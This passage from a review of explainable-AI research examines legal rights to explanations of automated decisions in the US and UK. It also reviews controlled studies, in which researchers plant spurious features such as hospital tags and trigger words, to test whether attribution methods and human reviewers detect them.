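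A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender relies on a credit score obtained from someone else. The lender must disclose the score and generally up to four key factors that lowered it. American applicants therefore automatically receive some of what the four German claimants went to court to get. But they don't receive the weights, and neither law gives them a right to have a human reconsider the decision.

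### California and Colorado

California's privacy agency has written broader rules for decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A system with a human reviewer falls outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret its output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

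A business must tell people before it uses such a system and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. On request, it must explain the system's logic in a way that lets the person understand how the system processed their data to produce an output about them. It must also explain how it used that output in the decision. This is close to the CJEU's reading of Article 15, except that the business may leave out trade secrets without first submitting them to a regulator or court.

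The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, so as of December 2026 Californians cannot yet demand these explanations. The rules may not apply to many lenders, because the underlying privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law already covers.

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI decisions in 2024. If an organisation used a high-risk AI system to make an unfavourable decision about someone, it had to disclose the principal reasons, how and to what degree the system had contributed, and the types and sources of data the system had processed. People could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. A company could withhold trade secrets, but had to tell the person that it was doing so and on what basis.

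Colorado legislators postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 so that they could reconsider it in another session. In December 2025, the president criticised it by name in an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of what Colorado originally wanted organisations to explain than of what they had to explain by the end of 2026.

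### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since relaxed Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions in more circumstances than EU law allows. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so a hospital could not freely let the tag model diagnose patients without meaningful human involvement.

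In return, an organisation must provide information about the decision, let the person make representations and contest it, and arrange human intervention on request. The person can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The British and European texts are similar on this point. Because the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment came after the UK had left the EU's jurisdiction, British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it.

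The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published draft guidance on the new provisions and consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026. The draft updates the regulator's earlier guidance on automated decisions and profiling to reflect the 2025 Act (ICO, 2026).

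## Do explanations expose a feature that nobody suspected?

A bank or hospital that has to explain a decision can disclose only what its explanation methods reveal, and its staff may not suspect that the model is faulty. Most of the successes described so far don't test whether the methods work when nobody suspects a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately chose training photos with snow behind the wolves, DeGrave and colleagues already distrusted the COVID-19 data, and TCAV tests only the concepts that someone names.

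Controlled tests come closer to answering this question. Researchers plant a spurious feature in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether explanations reveal it. Because they know which feature they planted, they can count failures as well as successes.

### A planted tag, stripe and blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted features in three sets of images. One contained hand X-rays, which a network had to sort into five stages of growth from infancy to after puberty. The others contained knee X-rays graded for arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds.

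The planted features were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. For each faulty model, the researchers added one of these to the training images of a single class. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children in the pre-puberty stage.

To confirm that a model relied on the feature, they calculated a *spurious score*. They took images that lacked the feature and that the model had placed in some other class, added the feature, and counted how many the model now placed in the class linked to it:

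score = P(linked class after adding the feature | another class before)

A model scores 0.9 if adding the tag makes it move 90 of 100 adult hands into the pre-puberty class. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the features, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every feature and every class. Because the score comes from an intervention, they judged explanations against changes in the model's behaviour.

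They then compared heatmaps in three ways.

| Measure | Heatmap | Compared with | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Faulty model, image with the feature | An ideal map that highlights only the feature | High |
| Cause for concern | Faulty model, image without the feature | A sound model's map of the same image | Low |
| False alarm | Sound model, image with the feature | The faulty model's map of the same image | Low |

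The cause-for-concern measure represents the situation of a developer who doesn't know about the feature and sees only images without it. If the faulty model's maps of those images look like a sound model's, the maps would not alert the developer to the problem.

The researchers measured resemblance with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and two variants of the gradient. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradients of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, and *guided backpropagation* discards negative signals as it works back through the network. Each cell in the table below gives the similarity for the tag, then for the blur.

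| Measure and images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, hands | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.13 |
| Known signal, knees | 0.51 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.18 | 0.47 / 0.17 | 0.76 / 0.31 |
| Known signal, dogs | 0.71 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.79 / 0.31 | 0.88 / 0.35 |
| Cause for concern, hands | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.75 / 0.64 |
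| Cause for concern, knees | 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.67 |
| Cause for concern, dogs | 0.42 / 0.38 | 0.41 / 0.33 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.71 |
| False alarm, hands | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.68 / 0.51 |
| False alarm, knees | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.45 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.58 |
| False alarm, dogs | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.47 | 0.73 / 0.73 |

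When the image contained the tag, the faulty model's maps resembled the ideal map at least moderately in most cases. The stripes gave similar results. For the blur, no similarity score exceeded 0.35, so even a developer who suspected blurring could hardly have confirmed it from these maps.

The blur result is less secure than it looks. A separate set of figures for the hand X-rays in the paper's appendix appears to report the same comparison with the ideal map, but its values for the blur run from 0.49 to 0.92. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

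### Whether the heatmaps look normal

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that heatmaps don't reveal the tag or the stripes to someone who doesn't know about them. Their own scale doesn't support this for three of the four methods. Seven of those methods' nine values for the tag fall in the range labelled weak similarity, and the other two are just above it, so the faulty model's maps of ordinary images looked rather different from a sound model's. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, produced maps that were much alike.

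A difference doesn't necessarily warn the developer, though, because the developer has one model and no sound counterpart to compare it with. Two sound networks might also produce maps that are only weakly similar, since Arends found that attributions varied widely between networks trained from different starting points. None of the three measures compares two sound models with each other, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference behind a value of 0.37 comes from the tag and how much is ordinary variation. The cause-for-concern values are compatible with the paper's conclusion, but they don't establish it.

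The measure also assumes that a developer who doesn't know about the feature never looks at an image that contains it. But a developer can see a feature without suspecting it. At the first hospital, 95 of the 100 sick patients have a tag on their X-ray, so a developer who had never thought about tags would see one almost immediately. Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't suspect the copyright tags on the horse photographs, but the tags were in the pictures they inspected. The known-signal values are the relevant ones for such a developer, and the tag did well on those.

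Adebayo and colleagues accept that someone could discover a feature this way, but argue that the critical step is choosing an image that contains it. Their argument is strongest for rare features. If only one X-ray in a thousand had a tag, a developer would probably inspect only untagged ones.

A developer who does look at tagged images can still get false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the sound model's maps with the ideal map that highlights only the tag. On the dog photographs, the similarity was 0.73 to 0.81 for the sound model and 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty one. With the plain gradient, the sound model's maps matched the ideal more closely than the faulty model's did (0.76 against 0.71). A bright tag in one of those maps would have been almost no evidence that the model relied on the tag. The gap was wider for the hand X-rays, where integrated gradients scored 0.46 for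 the sound model and 0.67 for the faulty one.

### Concepts and training images

The same study tested TCAV and influence functions. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would examine to judge a child's age. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV showed that the faulty model relied on them. It had trouble detecting the blur even when they tested that as a concept. It did not wrongly flag any sound models.

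The researchers then compared the two models' TCAV scores for the ordinary concepts, leaving out the planted feature, and found no statistically significant difference. They conclude that TCAV gives no hint of a feature the user hasn't named. That is plausible, because TCAV tests each concept separately, but a non-significant result doesn't prove that the scores were the same.

Instead of requiring people to name concepts, a program can cut the images into segments and treat recurring segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the cutting step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

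Influence functions did better with the blur. For all three planted features, the training images ranked most influential contained the feature more often when the model was faulty. But a user has to start from a test image that contains the feature and then notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

A popular check on such rankings could lead a developer to trust a faulty model more than a sound one. It counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image, on the theory that a good model learns about pre-puberty hands from other pre-puberty hands. The faulty models scored higher than the sound one, presumably because the planted feature made images within the class more alike.

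### A reply from Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the three measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between kinds of explanation. When they tested the measures on invented heatmaps, a perfect set scored 1.000 for known-signal detection and pure noise scored 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, the two scored 0.991 and 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the meaning of a given value seems to depend heavily on the images and the implementation.

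Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier, which tries to tell from a single explanation whether the model behind it was faulty.

1. Plant a feature in one class of images and train 100 faulty networks. Train 100 sound ones on clean data.
2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, labelled "faulty" or "sound".
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the explanation.
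4. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the score, and guessing would get 50%.

The reasoning behind this comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average error, measured in bits, is

error = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if faulty and sound models give identical explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. In practice, the classifiers weren't good enough for the formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report plain accuracy.

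The experiments used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional. Integrated gradients produced the heatmaps. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the accuracy over all images, and the second is the accuracy over only those images that lacked the feature and belonged to a class never linked to it.

| Images and planted feature | Heatmaps | Training-point ranking | Concept method |
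|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, small square | 79.9% / 59.0% | 88.7% / 86.0% | 71.5% / 57.8% |
| Flat, stripe | 83.1% / 68.9% | 88.1% / 82.9% | 70.7% / 59.6% |
| Flat, noise | 71.7% / 61.0% | 79.5% / 70.7% | 74.4% / 65.2% |
| 3D, small square | 100% / 100% | 67.5% / 61.5% | 59.5% / 56.2% |
| 3D, stripe | 99.6% / 99.7% | 86.7% / 84.4% | 72.0% / 63.6% |
| 3D, noise | 98.7% / 98.4% | 70.3% / 64.5% | 56.9% / 56.6% |

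Every score is above 50%, so a faulty model left traces even in its explanations of unaffected images. On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier could identify a faulty model almost perfectly from a heatmap. Cardozo and colleagues write that a person would see nothing obviously wrong with those heatmaps, and they call for new techniques to extract the hidden information.

Like the weak similarities in the earlier study, this result suggests that the maps do differ, so it fits those similarities better than it fits that study's conclusion. It is much weaker evidence that a developer could find an unknown feature. The classifier learned from 140 networks, half of which relied on the feature it had to detect, so anyone who could build that training set would already know about the feature. Cardozo and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each feature, so the scores don't show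 that a classifier trained on stripes would recognise a network that relies on squares.

### Planted words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They planted words in film reviews and online comments and checked whether attribution methods ranked those words at the top.

They used made-up words that didn't occur in the original data. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In the second, that word counted only if another particular word also appeared, and in the third, the order of two words determined the label. Adding examples with these planted words made each dataset 20% larger. Models trained on the mixture correctly classified at least 99.7% of a test set made up only of planted examples, while models trained on the original data got 50%, so the planted words must have caused the difference.

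For short film reviews, the table shows the share of top-ranked words that were planted. BERT is the language model that Ravuru and Srivastava also tested, and an LSTM is an older design that processes words in sequence.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
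| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM's ordered pairs. Small choices within a method also mattered. The figures for integrated gradients on BERT use a baseline of masked words. With a baseline of zeros, the score for one word fell from 0.71 to 0.29. The first row measures the gradient's overall size. Averaging the gradient's components instead reduced BERT's score from 0.99 to just over 0.4. All the figures come from a single run of each model, so small differences between them mean little.

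This is discouraging for someone looking for an unknown feature, even though one method was nearly perfect on BERT. Developers can check which method finds a planted shortcut in their own model, as Bastings and colleagues recommend, but they have to guess what type of shortcut to plant, and a method that found single words didn't necessarily find pairs. Running all the methods doesn't help much if they disagree. In one film review, one method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, while two others gave it the lowest.

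A shortcut made of two words can also be hard to see when a method finds only one of them. On the toxic comments, the LSTM's gradients usually ranked one planted word near the top and the other much lower. When the label depended on a word and its companion, a reader would have had to read through the top 26 words, on average, to find both.

### Planted marks on chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted features that resemble real faults in X-ray images. The task was to detect an enlarged heart. They added one of three features to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the scanner can cause, or a slanted bar that hid the lower part of the picture. The share was the same in the training and test images. Accuracy rose steadily with this share and was almost perfect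 at 100%, so relying on the planted feature would have raised a model's score on a held-out test.

To judge the explanations, they kept only images whose diagnosis changed when they added the planted feature. They then calculated what share of the altered pixels were among the 10% of pixels that the explanation highlighted most. They also checked whether the explanation changed when the diagnosis did.

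SHAP did extremely well with the tag but struggled with the bright lines. It scores whole patches of the image, and a patch can easily cover a small tag. The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation highlighted the planted feature about equally whether or not the network relied on it. This helps explain its results in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, where it had the highest known-signal values for the tag but was also the most prone to false alarms.

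Attri-Net performed best overall. It is an interpretable model that produces a map for each disease and then diagnoses from those maps with logistic regression. Sun and colleagues present this result as evidence for Rudin's view that interpretable models are better suited to high-stakes decisions, and they knew of no earlier evidence for it. The result gives that view some support, but Attri-Net is a different network from the one the other methods explained, and it may have relied on the planted features differently. In the paper's examples, SHAP tended to highlight only the planted feature, while Attri-Net also highlighted signs of an enlarged heart.

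Sun and colleagues' test supports explanations more than the earlier one does, largely because its task was easier. The feature was always in the image, and the researchers knew which pixels to count. They call experiments with people the ultimate assessment and leave them to future work.

### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to imagine deciding whether to deploy a classifier of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model, though 52 had no familiarity with the field. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals.

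The table gives the median ratings. Asterisks mark the results that the paper reports as statistically significant.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |

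Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who hadn't been warned, because none led them to reject the faulty model. Even among people who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected it.

The ratings are slightly more favourable to explanations than this summary. Without a warning, participants gave the faulty model a 4 if they saw no explanation and a 3 if they saw any of the three kinds. Heatmaps and TCAV had this effect without lowering the median for the sound model. Explanations seem to have moved people from leaning towards deployment to being undecided. That could help if an undecided reviewer orders more tests, but it wouldn't stop a hospital from installing the model.

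One-point differences in ratings also deserve caution, because participants who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model above the sound one, 4 to 3, though nothing they saw gave them an obvious reason to. A rating also doesn't show whether someone had identified the planted feature, since a person might mark a model down simply because its heatmaps looked messy.

### Clinicians and a biased model

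The participants in that study judged a model, whereas clinicians use one while diagnosing a patient and may get only a few chances to notice a problem with it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a systematic bias.

The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the model's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each reviewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

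With a standard model and its explanations, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. When the predictions came from a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points. Explanations didn't mitigate the harm, and clinicians still followed the biased model when they could see which features it used.

This is better evidence about practice than the dog classifier, because the participants were professionals working on a task they know. It doesn't show that explanations are useless for finding such a bias, because each clinician saw only six predictions and nobody had asked them to audit the model. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour blames the tools and says they need to communicate a model's reasons in a way that clinicians can understand.

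Other medical experiments mostly test whether explanations help people to use a model that works. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps wasn't statistically significant. In another study from the review, 118 people without medical expertise preferred counterfactual explanations to LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation on measures of understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those measures can't show whether anyone would notice a fault in the model, and greater trust in a faulty model would be a bad outcome.

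### Seeing the whole model

An interpretable model might do better, since its users can see the actual calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants saw house price predictions from functionally identical models, some of which displayed their inner workings while others were black boxes. The researchers also varied the number of input features.

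People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when that was to their advantage. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting for the model's sizeable mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

This result counts against the idea that anyone using a readable model will notice its faults. It is weaker evidence against Rudin and Caruana's proposal that developers and experts study the model before deployment. The participants were looking for mistakes in individual predictions. The asthma rule wasn't that kind of mistake, and the doctors who questioned it were looking at the rule itself.

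### Why the case studies are more encouraging

In the studies that favour explanations, the spurious feature was usually in the images that people inspected. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), a typical example, heatmaps for a model that classified skin lesions highlighted the dark corners of some pictures. Anyone who knew the task could see that the corners had nothing to do with cancer. The paper also warns that inspecting maps by eye would probably be impractical for a large test set. It suggests using them to check each new prediction, so that a doctor can ignore a diagnosis whose map clearly highlights the wrong area. Jabbour and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that busy clinicians would do this reliably.

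The people reading the explanations also differed. DeGrave and colleagues and Lapuschkin and colleagues were experts in their own methods, could generate as many heatmaps as they liked, and followed up suspicious ones by editing the images. A survey participant gets a fixed set of explanations and cannot test a hunch. The case studies are therefore a better guide to what a determined developer can achieve, while the experiments are a better guide to what happens when an organisation simply displays explanations to its staff.

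The studies also defined success differently. The husky-and-wolf study counted students who named snow or the background. Adebayo and colleagues required participants to reject the model, and Jabbour and colleagues required theirs to reach the right diagnosis despite the model. Someone might notice a strange heatmap and still fail both of the later tests.

The case studies are also hard to generalize from because nobody knows how many similar inspections missed a spurious feature. A team that inspects its heatmaps and finds nothing has little to publish, even if its model relies on a hospital tag. Controlled tests avoid this problem because researchers record every outcome, but the tests have to use features that somebody thought of in advance.

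Explanations have nevertheless exposed some features that nobody planted or expected. SpRAy revealed the blue padding around the aeroplane photographs, and integrated gradients showed that a network treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) applied a method called BEE to a classifier of notes on chest X-rays and reports that phrases such as "chest examination" were linked to the label "no finding". Notes about healthy patients often mention the examination, while notes about sick ones name the disease. The researchers then added "chest examination" to every note, which shouldn't have affected any label. The share of healthy notes that the classifier recognised rose by 2.1%, and the share of notes with a finding that it recognised fell by 2.2%, so the fault was real but small.

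These examples rule out the strongest form of the criticism, that explanations reveal only what people already suspect. They don't show how often an audit would succeed. Estimating that would take many models with different hidden faults, some models without faults for comparison, and auditors who have no hint of what the faults might be.

The last condition is hard to meet, even when the auditor is a machine. In their 2026 test, Fel and colleagues told the language model Claude that it was taking part in a study of shortcut learning, even in the instructions that didn't mention chest drains. A developer who has just trained a model with excellent accuracy has no such hint and may not think to look for shortcuts.

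## Does a high attribution show that a feature is used, predictive or spurious?

When a heatmap highlights a hospital tag, a developer might conclude that the model uses the tag, that the tag predicts disease, or that the tag is spurious. These are separate claims, although all three are true of the tag model at the first hospital. A model *uses* a feature if changing the feature would change its output. A feature is *predictive* if knowing it improves a guess at the right answer. A *spurious* feature must also lack a meaningful connection to the answer, and nobody can establish that from the model alone.

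Attribution methods analyze the model, so they are more likely to show that a feature is used than that it is predictive or spurious. But a high attribution may not show even use, because some heatmaps depend more on the input image than on the network.

### Does the heatmap depend on the network?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a model or training data. Some of the heatmaps closely resembled that output. A person judging such a heatmap by eye could mistake an outline of the tag for evidence that the network relies on the tag.

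They proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time. A fully random network has learned nothing, so a method that gives it nearly the same map as the trained network can't reveal what the trained network learned. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

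The maps from guided backpropagation barely changed even when all the weights were random. The plain gradient and GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests.

Integrated gradients gave mixed results. In the attribution map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the attributions, which distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it, lost all correlation with the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

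The shape remains because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and the baseline. With a black baseline, a white tag in a black corner will therefore stand out whatever the network has learned, unless the gradients at the tag are zero. This may have contributed to the false alarms in the planted-tag tests.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute the tests, arguing that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network and a trained one might both respond to it, and similar maps could both be right. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided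 backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test gives random noise high scores. Maps score higher the more they change when the model's weights are randomized, and random noise changes the most. A method that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would therefore get an excellent score.

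Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should sometimes stay much the same when layers are randomised. If the lower layers ignore a feature, the layers above can't respond to it, so the map should still give it little attribution after only the upper layers are randomised. In one network with connections that skip layers, the outputs also remained clearly correlated with the original outputs after a layer was randomised.

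As an alternative, they blurred the regions that each map rated highest in 1,000 photographs and measured how far the network's output fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

These criticisms do not justify using a method whose maps are independent of the model, and neither group of critics claims that they do. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether the weights affect the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation, which partly supports the original finding.

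Guided backpropagation remains a poor choice for finding spurious features, because it failed the more relevant test with planted marks on chest X-rays.

### When methods disagree

Even methods that pass may produce different attributions for the same decision. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. If one map highlights the tag and another the lungs, the developer has little evidence about which to trust.

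The methods may be measuring different things. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, the plain gradient and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function. They differ in which altered inputs they consider and in how they measure error. When a model's output has levelled off, the gradient can correctly show that fading the tag slightly has little effect, while integrated gradients correctly show that removing it has a larger one. A developer can resolve this kind of disagreement by deciding which change matters.

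*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead lets developers control the amount of disagreement when they train the model. It takes no position on whether explanations are trustworthy, and treats them as signals to use alongside other checks. That caution is sensible because two methods that agree after such training could still both miss the tag.

### A used feature that predicts nothing

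A model can depend heavily on a feature that contains no information about the answer by itself. Suppose two numbers describe each X-ray: the brightness of the lungs, x₁, and the brightness of an empty corner, x₂. Disease, y, adds 1 to the brightness of the lungs. A scanner setting, d, adds 1 to the brightness of the whole picture, including the corner. So

x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d

where y and d are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and neither affects the other. A model that subtracts the corner from the lungs is always right, because

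x₁ − x₂ = (y + d) − d = y

The last two columns below give SHAP values in the form most software uses. For a model that adds or subtracts its features, each value is the feature's term minus the average of that term.

| Patient | Lungs, x₁ | Corner, x₂ | Output | Credit to lungs | Credit to corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, dim picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Healthy, bright picture | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
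| Sick, dim picture | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Sick, bright picture | 2 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −0.5 |

For the sick patient with a dim picture, all the attribution goes to the corner rather than the lungs, which would probably make a developer suspect a spurious feature. But half the patients are sick whether the corner is bright or dark, so the corner doesn't predict disease on its own. Deleting it would also lower accuracy from 100% to 75%, because a model that sees only the lungs can diagnose patients when the lungs' brightness is 0 or 2 but has to guess when it is 1.

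Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable*, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. Stefan Haufe and colleagues warned in 2014 that a model may give such variables high importance. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for the importance that popular explanation methods assign to a suppressor in a simple problem with two features and correlated noise. Most of the methods they studied assigned importance to it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had earlier found the same in a simulation, for SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, among others. According to that paper, the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may vary between fields.

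*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that these results undermine several common uses of explanations. An auditor may find that a model gives weight to a sensitive attribute such as age, even though the model only uses it to remove the effect of age from other features. A counterfactual explanation for the sick patient with a dim picture could be that the model would have called them healthy if the corner had been brighter. This is true of the model, but brightening the corner would not change the patient's health. The paper calls for formal definitions of the problems explanations should solve, and criticizes methods that give credit to features that have no statistical association with the answer.

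That criterion is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about the disease but poor for someone who wants to find faults in the model, because the model uses the corner and a method that hid this would be unfaithful.

The dependence could also matter in deployment. Suppose a second hospital blacks out the corners of its images, so that x₂ is always 0. The model's output becomes y + d. If the model diagnoses disease whenever its output is above 0.5, it will wrongly flag every healthy patient with a bright picture, and its accuracy will fall to 75%. At a third hospital that leaves the corners alone, its accuracy stays at 100%. The attributions at the first hospital are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether using the corner is safe.

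### Two versions of the Shapley value

Another problem is that when features are correlated, a method may assign importance to a feature that the model never uses. Whether this happens with Shapley values depends on how the method represents missing features. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, describe the two most common choices. The *observational* version averages the model's output over people who share the known values. The *interventional* version keeps the known values and fills in the missing ones from everyone in the data, ignoring any correlation between known and missing features.

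Suppose a hospital X-rays half its patients on machine B, which tags every image, and the other half on machine A, which tags none. The model uses only the tag, outputting 1 if there is one and 0 if there isn't. For a patient scanned on machine B, the calculation is as follows.

| What is known | Observational output | Interventional output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tag only | 1 | 1 |
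| Machine only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tag and machine | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the tag** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Shapley value of the machine** | **0.25** | **0** |

The versions differ in the third row. Everyone scanned on machine B has a tag, so the observational version gives an output of 1 once the machine is known. The machine therefore gets half the credit, even though changing the machine entry would never change the model's output.

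The interventional version always gives zero to a feature that the model never reads, so a non-zero value, if computed exactly, proves that the model responds to the feature for at least some inputs. But those inputs may not describe any real patient. To fill in the third row, the software must run the model on a patient from machine B without a tag, and this hospital has no such patients. A second model that read only the machine would make the same diagnosis for every real patient, yet its interventional values would be 0 for the tag and 0.5 for the machine. Günther and colleagues use a similar construction to show that someone can change a model's SHAP values without changing any of its predictions on real data.

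For detecting spurious features, the interventional version seems the better choice despite this weakness. The second hospital may well have patients whose tag and machine don't match, and the developer needs to know how the model treats them. Günther and colleagues report that most software uses this version because it is much easier to estimate.

Neither version resolves the suppressor example. For the sick patient with a dim picture, the observational version gives the lungs and the corner 0.25 each.

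*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the example, one training run might produce a model that relies on the tag and another an equally accurate model that relies on the machine. A faithful ranking would have to change between the two models, so it would not be stable. Using the same ranking for both would misdescribe at least one of them. The only other option is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

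This matters little to someone auditing one particular model, since two different models should get different explanations. But a model's ranking may not show which feature predicts disease better, because the order may be due to chance in training.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether a developer can tell from an attribution alone how a model's output responds to small changes in a feature. They call one version of this task "identifying spurious features", but it tests only whether the model uses a feature, not whether the feature is spurious.

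The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the same attribution as it would from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

An example with a single feature shows how completeness causes problems. Suppose a model's output depends only on the tag's brightness, which runs from 0 (no tag) to 1 (fully visible), and the baseline is 0. For a fully visible tag, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

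| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Does fading the tag slightly change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
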